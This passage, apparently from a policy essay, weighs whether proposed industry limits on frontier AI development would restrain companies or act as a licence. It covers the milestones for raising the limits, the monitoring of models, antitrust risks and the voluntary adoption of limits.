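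The leading companies look more like the first kind, since they compete hard and their leaders say that competition makes it difficult to stop. A limit would probably restrain them, at least at first. The risk that it would act as a licence would grow over time, because OpenAI wants the limits to rise. According to Landymore, Altman said they could increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Investors could plan around a rising limit, just as Biogen planned around Cambridge's settled rules, and might treat each increase as a deadline for having the next model ready.

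The milestones that allow a limit to rise therefore matter as much as the number. A limit would slow a company very little if the company could raise it by declaring itself confident, but it might stay in place for a long time if outsiders first had to confirm that people could reliably monitor the current models. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which would make the limit permanent if the milestones were never met. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI said it would work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

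Rivals who agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. TechSpot reported in September that Altman's support for Amodei's earlier call to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That may be safer legally, but a company can drop limits it adopted on its own, as Anthropic did in February.
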